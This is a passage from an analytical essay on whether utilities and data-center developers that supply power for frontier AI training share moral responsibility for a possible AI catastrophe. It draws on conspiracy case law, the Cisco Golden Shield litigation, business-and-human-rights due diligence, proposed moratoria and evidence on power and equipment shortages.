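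This growth already affects the company's results. According to Benzinga's *Southern Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), data centers used 59 percent more of the company's electricity in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and the company may spend $100 billion on new plants and other investments over five years. Georgia Power's quarterly profit rose 22 percent to $1.52 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Southern Company Q3 2026 Earnings Beat* (2026) lists data centers as one cause, although warm weather also helped. Regulators generally let a utility earn a return on what it invests, so building for large customers can raise profits for decades.

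In *Lauria*, however, the court looked for a price that only a criminal customer would pay, and did not count an ordinary profit as a stake. Georgia Power supplies OpenAI on terms that the state commission's staff reviewed, and nothing suggests that it charges extra because frontier training is dangerous. It would earn just as much if OpenAI used the campus only for harmless models, whereas Direct Sales could not have made its money from Tate's lawful patients.

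Southern has also arranged to depend as little as possible on its customers' success. Its newer contracts include minimum bills that cover at least the full added cost of serving the customer, along with collateral and protection against early termination. Southern Company (2026) still warned investors that growth "driven primarily by data centers and other large load customers" requires heavy investment that it might not recover. Southern therefore has an interest in the continued expansion of the data-center industry, but a much weaker one in any single training run, since OpenAI's contract is about 15 percent of the total and many of the other customers may have nothing to do with frontier models.

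SB Energy has a more direct stake through its ties to SoftBank and OpenAI, so it gains from the laboratory's success as well as from selling it a service. But its owners want the models to work and sell, and they would presumably lose a great deal in a catastrophe. A financial stake can show that a supplier wants the training to go ahead, but not that it wants anyone to be harmed. The stake therefore supports the argument only if the training is itself wrong because it endangers other people.

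### Legitimate use, volume and the gravity of the harm

Lauria's second sign, that the goods or services supplied have no legitimate use, is clearly missing. A campus built entirely for AI can do other, useful work, even if frontier training is reckless.

The volume of the sale is more revealing. A warehouse does not need 3.2 gigawatts, so a utility that signs a contract for that much power knows that its customer plans computing on an enormous scale. But the tablet count mattered in *Direct Sales* because it exceeded any lawful need. The witnesses could say that an honest doctor used 400 tablets a year, and nobody can name a comparable figure for a laboratory. The lawful demand for computing is also huge, because hundreds of millions of people use these models. A supplier can tell from the size of the order that frontier training is possible at the site, but not whether the laboratory will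 do it carefully.

*Lauria* also treated sales as evidence of intent when they form a high proportion of the seller's business. Georgia Power has millions of other customers, but a developer that builds for a single tenant, or a company that runs a gas plant for one campus, may have no other income from the site. Here too, the proportion shows that the seller depends on the customer, and it suggests a bad intention only if what the customer does is bad. The proportion was not high in *Direct Sales*, where narcotics brought in about 15 percent of the company's revenue.

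A different passage in *Lauria* helps the argument more than the three signs do. Fleming wrote that if the crime is serious enough, a court may infer intention from knowledge alone. An answering-service operator who knew that a customer was using the service to collect ransoms might be guilty even without inflated prices or unusual volume, and so might a seller of gasoline who knew that the buyer was making firebombs for terrorists. Gasoline is plentiful and generic, so clear knowledge of a grave enough harm seems able to outweigh both of those excuses. According to the opinion, people have a much stronger duty to dissociate themselves from serious crimes than from petty ones, because in petty cases the meddling of amateur policemen may do more damage than the offense.

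A catastrophe that killed many people would be worse than any crime on Fleming's list. If the duty to stay clear of other people's wrongs grows with the harm, power companies and builders should consider dangers that a sugar merchant could ignore. However, the gasoline seller in the example knows what the buyer is going to do. No one at Georgia Power or Crusoe knows that a model trained on their campus will cause a disaster, and its developer hopes it won't. At most they know of a risk, and informed people disagree about its size. Fleming's opinion also left open whether knowledge alone is enough for every serious crime. The court didn't need to decide that because the offense in Lauria's case was a misdemeanor.

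The friend who hands her car keys to a drinker does wrong even without knowing that the drinker will hit anyone, which suggests how to fill the gap. A supplier could likewise know that a laboratory was taking an unacceptable risk without knowing how it would end. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether frontier training today is like drunk driving or more like driving a new kind of car.

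### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The closest real case to the argument in steps concerns Cisco Systems, the American maker of networking equipment. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued Cisco in 2011, accusing it of helping the Chinese government find and torture them. A trial judge dismissed the case before anyone had tested the evidence, so the appeal judges had to assume that the allegations were true, though no court has found that they were.

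Justice Sonia Sotomayor set out the allegations in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). The Communist Party wanted a national system, the Golden Shield, for tracking Falun Gong members online, but Chinese engineers lacked the skill to build it, so the Party invited American companies to submit designs. Cisco pursued the contract aggressively and promised in its Chinese marketing to tailor the equipment to the campaign against Falun Gong. Its engineers in California designed a system that recognized the online habits of believers, and they supported and upgraded it for years. The plaintiffs told the appeals court that none of the torture could have occurred "without Cisco's essential contributions" (quoted in Scheffer, *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, 2026). Cisco denies wrongdoing and says that it doesn't customize its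 products to facilitate repression (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*, 2026).

If the allegations are true, Cisco has none of the filling station's three excuses, because it had a skill the buyer could not find at home, built the system for this use, and knew what the use was. Few people would then accept the defense that it only sold networking equipment, and that reaction is some evidence for premise 6. Cisco also denies the alleged customization, as one would expect if it thought that tailoring made the charge worse. But the plaintiffs also alleged that Cisco's executives expressly supported the persecution, and most people would consider a company that did so guilty even if its equipment had been ordinary and easy to replace. The case therefore cannot show how much blame scarcity and tailoring would justify by themselves, which matters here because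 no one has accused a utility or a developer of wanting an AI catastrophe.

On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco. The plaintiffs had relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain violations of international law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, held that courts may not create new rights to sue under it, because that power belongs to Congress and such cases interfere with foreign policy. She also held that a 1991 law against torture, which applies to anyone who "subjects" a person to it, doesn't cover those who only help. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) notes that only Justice Sotomayor dissented on the second point.

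The U.S. Supreme Court did not have to judge what Cisco had done. As with the Cox ruling, a supplier can win in court without showing that it did nothing wrong. When the Court agreed in January to hear the case, it left out the one question in Cisco's petition that bears directly on blame: whether someone who helps must intend the abuse or need only know about it. Barrett acknowledged that these lawsuits often involve "heinous and inhumane acts" and wrote that the political branches or other countries might provide a remedy. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, objected that the Court could have sent the case back for judges to examine the evidence. He added that victims may still be able to sue in state and foreign courts.

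### When the customer's project is legal

Defenders of the suppliers can object that the acts in these comparisons, which were distilling without paying the tax, selling morphine to addicts, prostitution and torture, were all illegal. Frontier training is legal, and governments encourage it. They can argue that a supplier cannot be an accomplice if there is no crime.

This is right about criminal liability, and no prosecutor could use *Direct Sales* against Georgia Power. But a person can be morally complicit in something that no law forbids. Someone who typed up the lists for a lawful but cruel eviction might well feel that she had a part in it. The cases offer considered judgments about the link between a supplier and someone else's act, and those judgments can be useful whatever makes the act wrong. Fleming himself distinguished acts that are evil in themselves from acts that are "merely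 prohibited", and he was readier to hold a supplier responsible for the first kind. The seriousness of the harm mattered in his reasoning, as well as the fact that a statute forbade it.

Guilt for conspiracy also requires more than moral blame does. Rutledge noted that a seller may be quite careless, or may keep selling despite strong suspicions, without becoming a conspirator. Courts keep the crime narrow because a conviction can mean prison and because prosecutors could otherwise use it as a dragnet, but neither reason applies to moral blame.

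Still, because training is legal, suppliers lack guidance that the argument needs them to have. When a law forbids an activity, suppliers know that the public has judged it wrong. They also have a standard for recognizing it, so a wholesaler can compare a doctor's order with what honest doctors use. The power company has no such standard and would have to decide for itself whether a laboratory's training was reckless. Someone who believes that current frontier training is clearly reckless will think this a poor excuse. For everyone else, the participant view only establishes what suppliers would be answerable for if the laboratory were doing wrong and they were in a position to know it.

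## Views that rest on due diligence or on public decision

The argument that suppliers are participants depends partly on how hard they are to replace. Two other views do not rely on that premise. The first, from the field of business and human rights, is that every company must look for harms connected with its business and do what it can about them. The second is that the public should decide through its laws whether these campuses are built, and that a supplier may rely on that decision.

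### Causing, contributing and being linked

The main text of the due-diligence view is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They apply to companies of every size and industry, though they are not a treaty and no court enforces them. Under the Principles, a company should find out how its business might harm people's rights, act on what it finds, check whether that worked, and report on it. It should consider possible harms as well as actual ones, and an AI catastrophe that killed people would violate their right to life.

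How much a company must do depends on its relation to the harm, and a 2012 guide by the UN human rights office gives examples. A factory that exposes its workers to hazardous conditions without safety equipment *causes* harm, so it must stop and make amends. A clothing brand *contributes* to harm if it changes an order at the last minute without moving the deadline, and so pushes its supplier into breaking labor standards. The brand must end its own part, use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm, and help put things right for the workers. A bank is *directly linked* to harm if it lends to a company that evicts a community in breach of standards it had agreed with the bank. The bank must use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm, but it doesn't have to compensate the people evicted.

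Leverage here means the ability to change a business partner's conduct. A company with too little of it should try to get more, for instance by joining with others that deal with the same partner. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot address every harm at once should also begin with the most severe harms and those that nobody could put right later. An AI catastrophe would therefore rank near the top even if it were unlikely.

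Scarcity matters in this scheme because a supplier that is hard to replace can ask more of its customer. But a supplier with many competitors is still linked to the harm and must use whatever leverage it has.

In 2017 a group of large banks argued in a discussion paper that a bank would not normally contribute to harm through its lending, because the harm came from the client's activities and not its own. Ruggie objected that there is a continuum between contributing to harm and merely being linked to it. A company's place on that continuum depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and what it did to reduce the risk. Money is at least as generic as electricity, so his reply suggests that a company can contribute to harm even if it sells only a generic input.

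### The OECD's guidance

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has its own Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which use the same three relations. Its general due-diligence guidance of 2018 adds that a contribution must be substantial, which excludes minor or trivial ones, and treats leaving a business relationship as a last resort. Governments that adhere to the Guidelines, including the United States, must maintain an office that hears complaints against companies but can only mediate and make recommendations.

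The OECD has also issued due-diligence guidance on responsible AI. A power company or landowner can have responsibilities even if that guidance does not name it, because the OECD's general Guidelines cover all sectors. A 2023 revision of the Guidelines made explicit that a company's business relationships include those with buyers and users of its products and services. This covers a utility's relationship with a laboratory and a developer's relationship with its tenant.

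### Where a utility and a developer belong

Georgia Power would be at least directly linked to a catastrophe caused by a model that OpenAI had trained with the utility's electricity. "Directly" is a little misleading, since the test is whether a business relationship connects the harm to the company's product, however many steps lie between them.

An obvious objection is that this links a utility to every wrong that anyone commits using its electricity. Due diligence addresses this by allowing a company with many business relationships to concentrate on those where the risk of harm is greatest. Georgia Power therefore need not investigate its households, and it can easily identify a customer contracting for 3.2 gigawatts. The duty to serve may prevent the utility from turning that customer away, but the utility can still ask how the laboratory tests its models.

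The terms a utility sets could move it toward contributing to a catastrophe. Under minimum bills like those in Southern Company's newer contracts, a laboratory that pauses a training run for safety reasons may save little on electricity. This effect is probably small compared with the cost of leaving the chips idle, and a utility could remove it by exempting safety pauses from the minimum. Due diligence is supposed to catch side effects like this, even though few people would call the present terms a contribution to catastrophe.

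A developer is further along Ruggie's continuum toward contributing to harm than a utility is, because it has one known tenant and can ask questions before it signs the lease. If it asks nothing about safety and the laboratory turns out to have been reckless, there is a fair case that it contributed. The case is weaker if it asked, got credible answers and wrote some protection into the lease. On this view, a developer's blame depends as much on what it did to learn about and reduce the risk as on what it built.

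People in the field are already applying these ideas to data centers, though not to dangerous models. Clements (2026), in *Engines of progress or machines of exploitation*, an essay for the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, endorses the demand for human-rights due diligence on new sites. The harms he describes are pollution, water shortages, higher bills, displacement and the concentration of wealth. Two of his points also apply to catastrophic risk. He observes that safeguards become much harder to strengthen once the parties have signed the deal and invested the money. He also cites a report that Meta concealed its identity from Dutch local authorities until negotiations over a huge data center had ended. Anyone who doesn't know who the customer is cannot investigate what it does.

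This view is attractive because it gives a supplier a duty without requiring it to decide first whether frontier training is wrong. A serious possibility of grave harm is enough to require inquiry, so the lack of an agreed standard for safe training is a reason to ask more questions. The view's weakness is that it offers much more guidance on procedure than on when to stop. A developer could commission a report, hold meetings with the laboratory, publish a summary and then build exactly what it had already planned. The Guiding Principles tell it to consider leaving if the risk stays severe and its leverage fails, but they do not specify how large a chance of catastrophe is too large. Companies have little experience of judging that, and many people would prefer elected officials to make the judgment.

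### A moratorium until Congress acts

The clearest proposal for a public decision is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress enacts laws to protect the public from AI. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site of more than 20 megawatts that has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Since work may not "commence or proceed", builders would also have to stop work on half-finished campuses.

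To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that expressly lift it and impose three requirements. First, the federal government would have to review AI products before release and approve only those that are safe, including for "the future of humanity". Second, workers would have to share in the economic gains. Third, new data centers could not raise household bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would need union labor and the consent of affected communities. The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws.

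The findings at the start of the bill state its safety grounds explicitly. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. They also quote the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training for six months, and a later call by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, called the bill a "reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), released three months later by the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, has nearly the same summary but refers to "long-term economic and social stability" instead of the future of humanity. Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of "existential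 harm".

The bill is an indirect safety measure. It would freeze the growth of computing capacity but let existing campuses run, so OpenAI could keep training at Abilene. The federal review would apply to products before their release, not to training runs, and a laboratory can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before any release. The bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to report every quarter on each AI data center. The reports must cover eleven subjects, from cooling chemicals to wages, and include the site's agreements on land and utilities, but they need not include any information about the models.

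The bill has not come close to passing. The Senate version went to the Commerce Committee in March 2026. The House version, introduced in June with nine cosponsors, was still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, in which data centers were a major issue. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill on November 17. Jim McGovern, one of the cosponsors, said the White House was "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI". Unless the bill passes before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it.

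The main objection to a moratorium is that it would help China. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reported that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected the idea. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called it a "surrender flag", and the Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed. Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, adds that a moratorium would be open-ended, because Congress would have to agree on labor policy, civil rights and the meaning of safe AI before the freeze could end. He concedes that the United States has a large lead, with 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, against about 10 percent for China. But he thinks the speed of building matters more than the existing stock, and that China is catching up on everything except advanced chips.

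The complaint that the freeze is open-ended is strong, because someone who cared only about catastrophe would have no reason to keep it in place over subsidies or apprenticeships. The objection about China is harder to assess. The export ban is meant to answer it, and Lacalle himself says chips are what China lacks. But he also expects Chinese chipmakers to close the gap, and an American law could not stop them.

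### Faster building, and who pays for it

Federal policy has instead moved toward faster construction. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a law that shortens environmental reviews of energy and infrastructure projects, limits who can sue over them, and makes it harder for courts to block construction. Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reported that the administration expects the law to enable more data centers, and that new ones will need plans to pay for the extra electricity or build their own supply. The law had support from both parties. Hindustan Times' *Trump signs bipartisan bill to speed up US energy and infrastructure projects* reported that 46 House Democrats voted for it, two weeks after McGovern and his colleagues called for a moratorium.

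The bill's drafters had AI training in mind. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), which analyzed the bill before it passed, notes that the definition of a data center expressly included "artificial intelligence training and deployment". But the definition was meant to settle who pays for power lines. The protections for other customers began at 20 megawatts. Sanders chose the same threshold for a very different purpose.

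The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) is also about costs, and none of its five commitments concerns what the data centers compute. Seven technology companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, signed it in March. They promised to build or buy new power for their data centers, pay for grid upgrades, and pay for the capacity built for them whether they use it or not. They also promised to hire locally and to lend their backup generators to the grid in emergencies.

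In July the administration extended the pledge to suppliers and governors. Southern Company and DTE Energy are among the utilities that have signed (American Nuclear Society, *The Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). By late November the list had 327 names (Broadband Breakfast, *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality*, 2026). The pledge is voluntary, and it may not save households much. Colman, Miller and Long (2026), in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge*, cited energy-market experts who doubted that it would protect households. Boak (2026), in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, also thought the savings unclear and quoted Trump's description of the pledge as "PR help".

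However, a utility that has signed has accepted a responsibility that no law imposed on it, so it cannot easily argue that its only responsibilities are legal ones. It could still argue that it is responsible for effects it causes itself, such as higher bills, but not for what a laboratory does.

### The pause in Texas

Texas has shown that a state government can stop data-center projects. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered the state's utility regulators and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to halt approvals for new data centers until they had audited them (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The pause was narrower than Abbott's description of it as a pause on all new data centers. According to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026), ERCOT said it could stop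 grid connections only for sites requesting at least 75 megawatts. The pause did not cover sites with their own power plants and no grid connection.

In September Abbott closed much of that gap by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data-center projects, including the air permits that on-site power plants need. ERCOT expected to finish its audit in December. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the pause has no fixed end date. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has said she will halt new projects until Texas has new safeguards.

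Abbott ordered the pause because of concerns about grid reliability, household bills and water. The audit covers more than 400 data centers. According to Fox 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*, developers must report their expected power and water use, cooling technology, noise, lighting, traffic, tax breaks and ownership. If Texas later approves a campus on that basis, its officials will have judged that the grid and rivers can support it without assessing whether the models trained there are safe.

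### Whether public approval settles the matter

Suppose a contractor builds a dam that the legislature approved after hearings about the villages it would flood. He can reasonably say that the decision to flood them was not his. The legislature heard from the villagers and from the towns that needed the water, answers to voters, and could have rejected the dam. If contractors built only the dams they thought worthwhile, the outcome would depend on who owned the building materials.

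Defenders of the suppliers can say the same about training campuses, and they can draw on Sanders, who objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions about the future of humanity. If the owners of laboratories shouldn't make those decisions, it is hard to see why the board of a power company should make them by withholding electricity. Someone could therefore campaign for the moratorium and still think that suppliers do nothing wrong by building until it passes. Defenders can add that Congress knows about the danger, since a bill before it includes experts' warnings. Most lawmakers rejected the idea of a moratorium, and Congress then passed a law to speed up construction.

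But approval can only settle the questions that officials considered. If the hearings on the dam had dealt only with the villages, and the contractor then learned that the site was on an earthquake fault, his permit would not justify continuing to build. The approvals for training campuses have the same gap. Regulators in Georgia and Texas examined costs, reliability and water, and the federal permitting law deals with environmental review and electricity costs. Congress's failure to pass the moratorium is weaker evidence than the defenders suggest, because a bill can stall in committee for many reasons. A legislator might also oppose a freeze on building because she would rather regulate the laboratories directly, which would not mean she had accepted the risk of catastrophe on the public's behalf.

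Being allowed to do something also differs from being ordered to do it, and only utilities with a duty to serve are under anything like an order. The Guiding Principles treat a company's responsibility as separate from its government's and as going beyond obeying the law. Suppliers also try to influence the government decisions they would rely on. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members build and operate data centers, has testified to Congress on their behalf, and its president says that data centers "are not optional infrastructure". A catastrophe could also kill people outside Georgia, to whom a commission there does not answer.

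On balance, a supplier may fairly rely on existing approvals for effects on the grid, bills and water, which officials have examined and understand better than it does. It cannot yet rely on them for the danger of the models. It therefore has a duty to inquire and to use its influence, which is much weaker than a duty to refuse and does not limit the public's right to decide. If Congress required the review of AI products that the moratorium bill describes, suppliers would have a much better defense for models that passed, but not for a model that caused harm before it was submitted for approval.

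## Is power the binding constraint, and can a supplier be replaced?

The argument that suppliers are participants depends on the premise that power and sites for a gigawatt campus are scarce, so a laboratory that lost its supplier could not soon replace it. This premise combines two claims, and either can be true without the other. Power might limit the growth of AI training even if every power company is replaceable, just as a rich tenant can soon find another landlord in a city short of apartments. Conversely, a company that owns the only substation near a finished campus might be very hard to replace, even in a country with electricity to spare.

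The answer also depends on what "power" means. The United States may have enough electricity while Virginia has too little, or Virginia may have enough while a data-center campus there waits three years for a transformer.

### Electricity as such

A constraint is binding if it is the one that limits output, so that more of anything else wouldn't help. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that electricity is the binding constraint on American AI. American power plants could produce 1,318 gigawatts if all of them ran at full output, 172 gigawatts more than in 2010. But much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which may produce little when demand peaks. In its planning, PJM, which runs the country's largest grid, counts a coal plant at 84 percent of its full output, an onshore wind farm at 34 percent and a solar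 farm at 13 percent. When CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country, it found that dependable capacity had stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen.

The stagnation did little harm because demand hardly grew in those years. CSIS says that the country now has effectively no spare capacity, and that every new gigawatt of data centers needs a gigawatt of new, dependable generation in the same region. It also claims that the largest technology companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already own.

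AI companies say much the same. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. These companies would benefit if governments made power plants easier to build, so they have a reason to emphasize the shortage.

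Ostrovsky (2026), in Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, thinks American power supply will "probably" keep up with demand. If the trend continues, AI data centers in the United States could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, not far below the 120 gigawatts that all American industry used on average in 2025. But he notes that generation stopped growing when demand did, and that inflation-adjusted electricity prices have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s. He expects supply to respond because energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. In December 2025, four of his colleagues published an article subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think", which appears in Epoch AI's collection *AI energy use*.

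Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant, told Fortune (2026) that American electricity companies had forgotten how to build after 25 years of little growth. He said data centers account for only about half of the new electricity demand, and electric vehicles, electric heating and factories make up the rest.

The IT power of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, which suggests that a lack of power has not stopped builders so far. But the developers of today's largest sites arranged their power a year or more ago, so this growth is poor evidence of how hard power is to arrange now.

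Chips may also run out before power does. Chinese industry pays on average 30 percent less for electricity than American industry, yet China has been slower to bring new computing power online. The Daily Star reports that Bernstein, a research firm, sees this as a sign that American export controls on chips are still holding China back. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that gas turbines, transformers, advanced chips and other computer parts have all become harder to get over the past year. A laboratory that found more power might therefore lack the chips to use it.

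Alec Litowitz, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov estimate that American AI systems produce about 125 tokens, or pieces of words, per person per day, while the available electricity could support about 44,500, according to AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026). They conclude that hardware limited output at 2024 levels of equipment and that power will be the limit by 2028. The gap is so wide that even large errors would not change the conclusion about 2024. The forecast for 2028 is less secure because it depends on how many chips manufacturers produce and how much electricity goes to AI. The forecast also covers the output of finished models, and training might reach its limit at a different time.

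CSIS and Ostrovsky disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both think the country can generate more electricity, but they differ on whether it can do so soon enough. CSIS's main concern is "speed-to-power", the time it takes a site to get electricity, and Ostrovsky accepts that grid connections have been a bottleneck for AI companies.

### What a year of waiting costs

A rough calculation shows why laboratories pay so much to avoid waiting. Assume a one-gigawatt gas plant used to cost $3.5 billion. GE Vernova, an American maker of gas turbines, expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). If the price of the whole plant rose by half, it would now cost about $5.3 billion. That probably overstates the increase, since turbines are only part of a plant.

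A power plant large enough to run OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene would cost $4.2 billion to $6.3 billion. That would add 13 to 20 percent to the cost of the campus, which Epoch AI estimates at $31.2 billion.

If two-thirds of the $31.2 billion, about $21 billion, paid for chips and related hardware that lose their value over five years, leaving them idle for a year wastes about $4 billion. That is close to the older price of the plant, which would last for decades.

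The comparison is even more lopsided for the electricity itself. At 70 percent of capacity, the campus would use about 7.4 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Paying ten cents per kilowatt-hour instead of five would add about $370 million to the annual bill, roughly the cost of leaving the chips idle for a month.

These figures could be too high, because a company that expects a delay can postpone its chip deliveries or install the chips elsewhere. They could also be too low, because they leave out lost customers and the advantage a delay gives rivals. Either way, a laboratory will pay more for early power than a steel mill could afford.

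Paying more only moves a laboratory up the queue, though. If OpenAI outbids a factory for a turbine, the factory waits, but if it outbids Anthropic, Anthropic waits and the two laboratories together have no more power than before. So each laboratory may be able to replace a supplier even when the laboratories as a group cannot all get what they want.

### One region's grid

Shortages are easier to show for particular regions. PJM serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions in which power plant owners promise that their plants will be available in a future year. PJM Interconnection's *PJM Capacity Auction Procures 138,318 MW of Generation Resources* (2026) announced that the July auction for 2028–29 had fallen 6,831 megawatts short of what the grid needs to keep shortages to one in ten years. The previous auction, which fell about 6,500 megawatts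 short, was the first in which the region as a whole missed its target.

The latest gap is five to six times the demand of the Abilene campus. PJM Interconnection says that it will have thinner reserves and run a greater risk, but it still expects a reserve margin of 14.7 percent, so the gap does not mean there will be blackouts. In August it asked the federal energy regulator to approve a special purchase of extra capacity. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM thinks data-center demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038.

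ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028, according to Works in Progress. In October 2025 it had requests to connect 143.5 gigawatts of data centers, although the highest demand it had ever met was 85.9 gigawatts. Many of those data centers will never be built. Developers often apply for the same project in several places, or before they have a customer, and applicants nationwide have withdrawn 72 percent of the connection requests made since 2000.

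These speculative applications still delay the serious ones. CSIS reported that data centers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, may wait up to seven years for power. The utility AEP Ohio stopped making new data-center connections, according to NYU Development Research Institute's *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026). New power plants must also wait to connect, which worsens the shortage. Their median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

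Money does not solve the problem because grid engineers study applications for new plants in the order they join the queue. Applying costs almost nothing, and if one applicant withdraws, the engineers may have to repeat the studies for those behind it. Works in Progress describes a wind farm that was already running when such a repeat raised its share of the cost of upgrading the grid from $33.5 million to $99 million. A laboratory willing to pay hundreds of millions of dollars to have a new plant connected a year sooner has nobody to pay. The magazine proposes auctioning places in the queue, which would let laboratories buy earlier places and would move others further back.

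Campuses could also use less power when demand peaks. Engineers design a grid for those few hours a year, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. According to Ostrovsky, the grid could free 76 gigawatts if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, all of it at peak times. *Bridging the Gap* (Long and Lee, 2025), a Goldman Sachs paper, puts the slack at 76 to 126 gigawatts. A 0.25 percent cut is equivalent to shutting a campus down for 22 hours a year. At Abilene this would waste about $10 million of chip time on the assumptions above, which is trivial compared with the cost of a year's delay.

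Ostrovsky adds that if data centers could easily cut their power use, they would already be doing it. A training run can involve hundreds of thousands of chips working together, and reducing power to part of a campus poses considerable technical problems. But OpenAI's agreement with Georgia Power allows for such cuts, so at least one laboratory thinks it can manage them.

A power shortage in one region matters much less if a laboratory has not yet chosen a site. A company that serves customers over the internet may want to be in Northern Virginia to be near the internet cables that meet there, but training doesn't require this. CSIS found that developers of training sites were already looking for states with faster access to power. Louisiana and Mississippi, which had almost no data-center capacity, have attracted multi-gigawatt projects. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the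 Power Grid?* (2026) likewise found bottlenecks in individual regions but no general shortage of electricity. The seven-year wait in Virginia is therefore weak evidence about training campuses. Choosing another region will help less as the quicker regions fill up, or if their governments follow Texas in suspending approvals.

### Turbines and transformers

A developer that avoids the grid still needs equipment, and manufacturers have queues too. In 2025 CSIS reported that delivery dates for large gas turbines stretched past 2028. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the company had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for 2031. In October the company said it expected to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of the year (dpa-AFX, *KI-Stromhunger*, 2026).

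These dates apply to new customers. A developer that reserved turbines two years ago may receive them on time, and one that did not may be able to take over another buyer's order. According to ServerNews, only about a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers are data-center operators, so a laboratory would often be bidding against buyers with less money. Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi also make large turbines, but they have long backlogs too.

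Developers can also generate electricity from gas without large turbines. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*, a law firm's guide, gives a typical wait of two to four years for large turbines and one to three years for reciprocating engines, which work like a truck engine. Developers can install these engines in small groups and run the first few before the rest are in place, though the engines may pollute more for the same amount of electricity. Fuel cells are another option, and Oracle chose them for its New Mexico campus. A refusal by one turbine maker, or even a shortage of large turbines everywhere, would therefore delay power and make it more expensive, but would not cut it off.

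Transformers are harder to avoid, because a large campus needs them whether its power comes from the grid or from a plant next door. Foley & Lardner puts the wait for large transformers at one to three years, while the NYU Development Research Institute says lead times have grown from 24–30 months before the AI boom to four or five years. The estimates may cover different sizes of transformer or different dates. An OpenAI manager told The Information that transformers were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own, which suggests that even a company with OpenAI's money could not get them sooner by paying another manufacturer.

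According to the NYU Development Research Institute, nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data centers planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, and power equipment was the bottleneck. Other causes probably contributed. Project Jupiter in New Mexico has struggled more with permits and its pipeline than with late deliveries, and some projects lose their financing or customers.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

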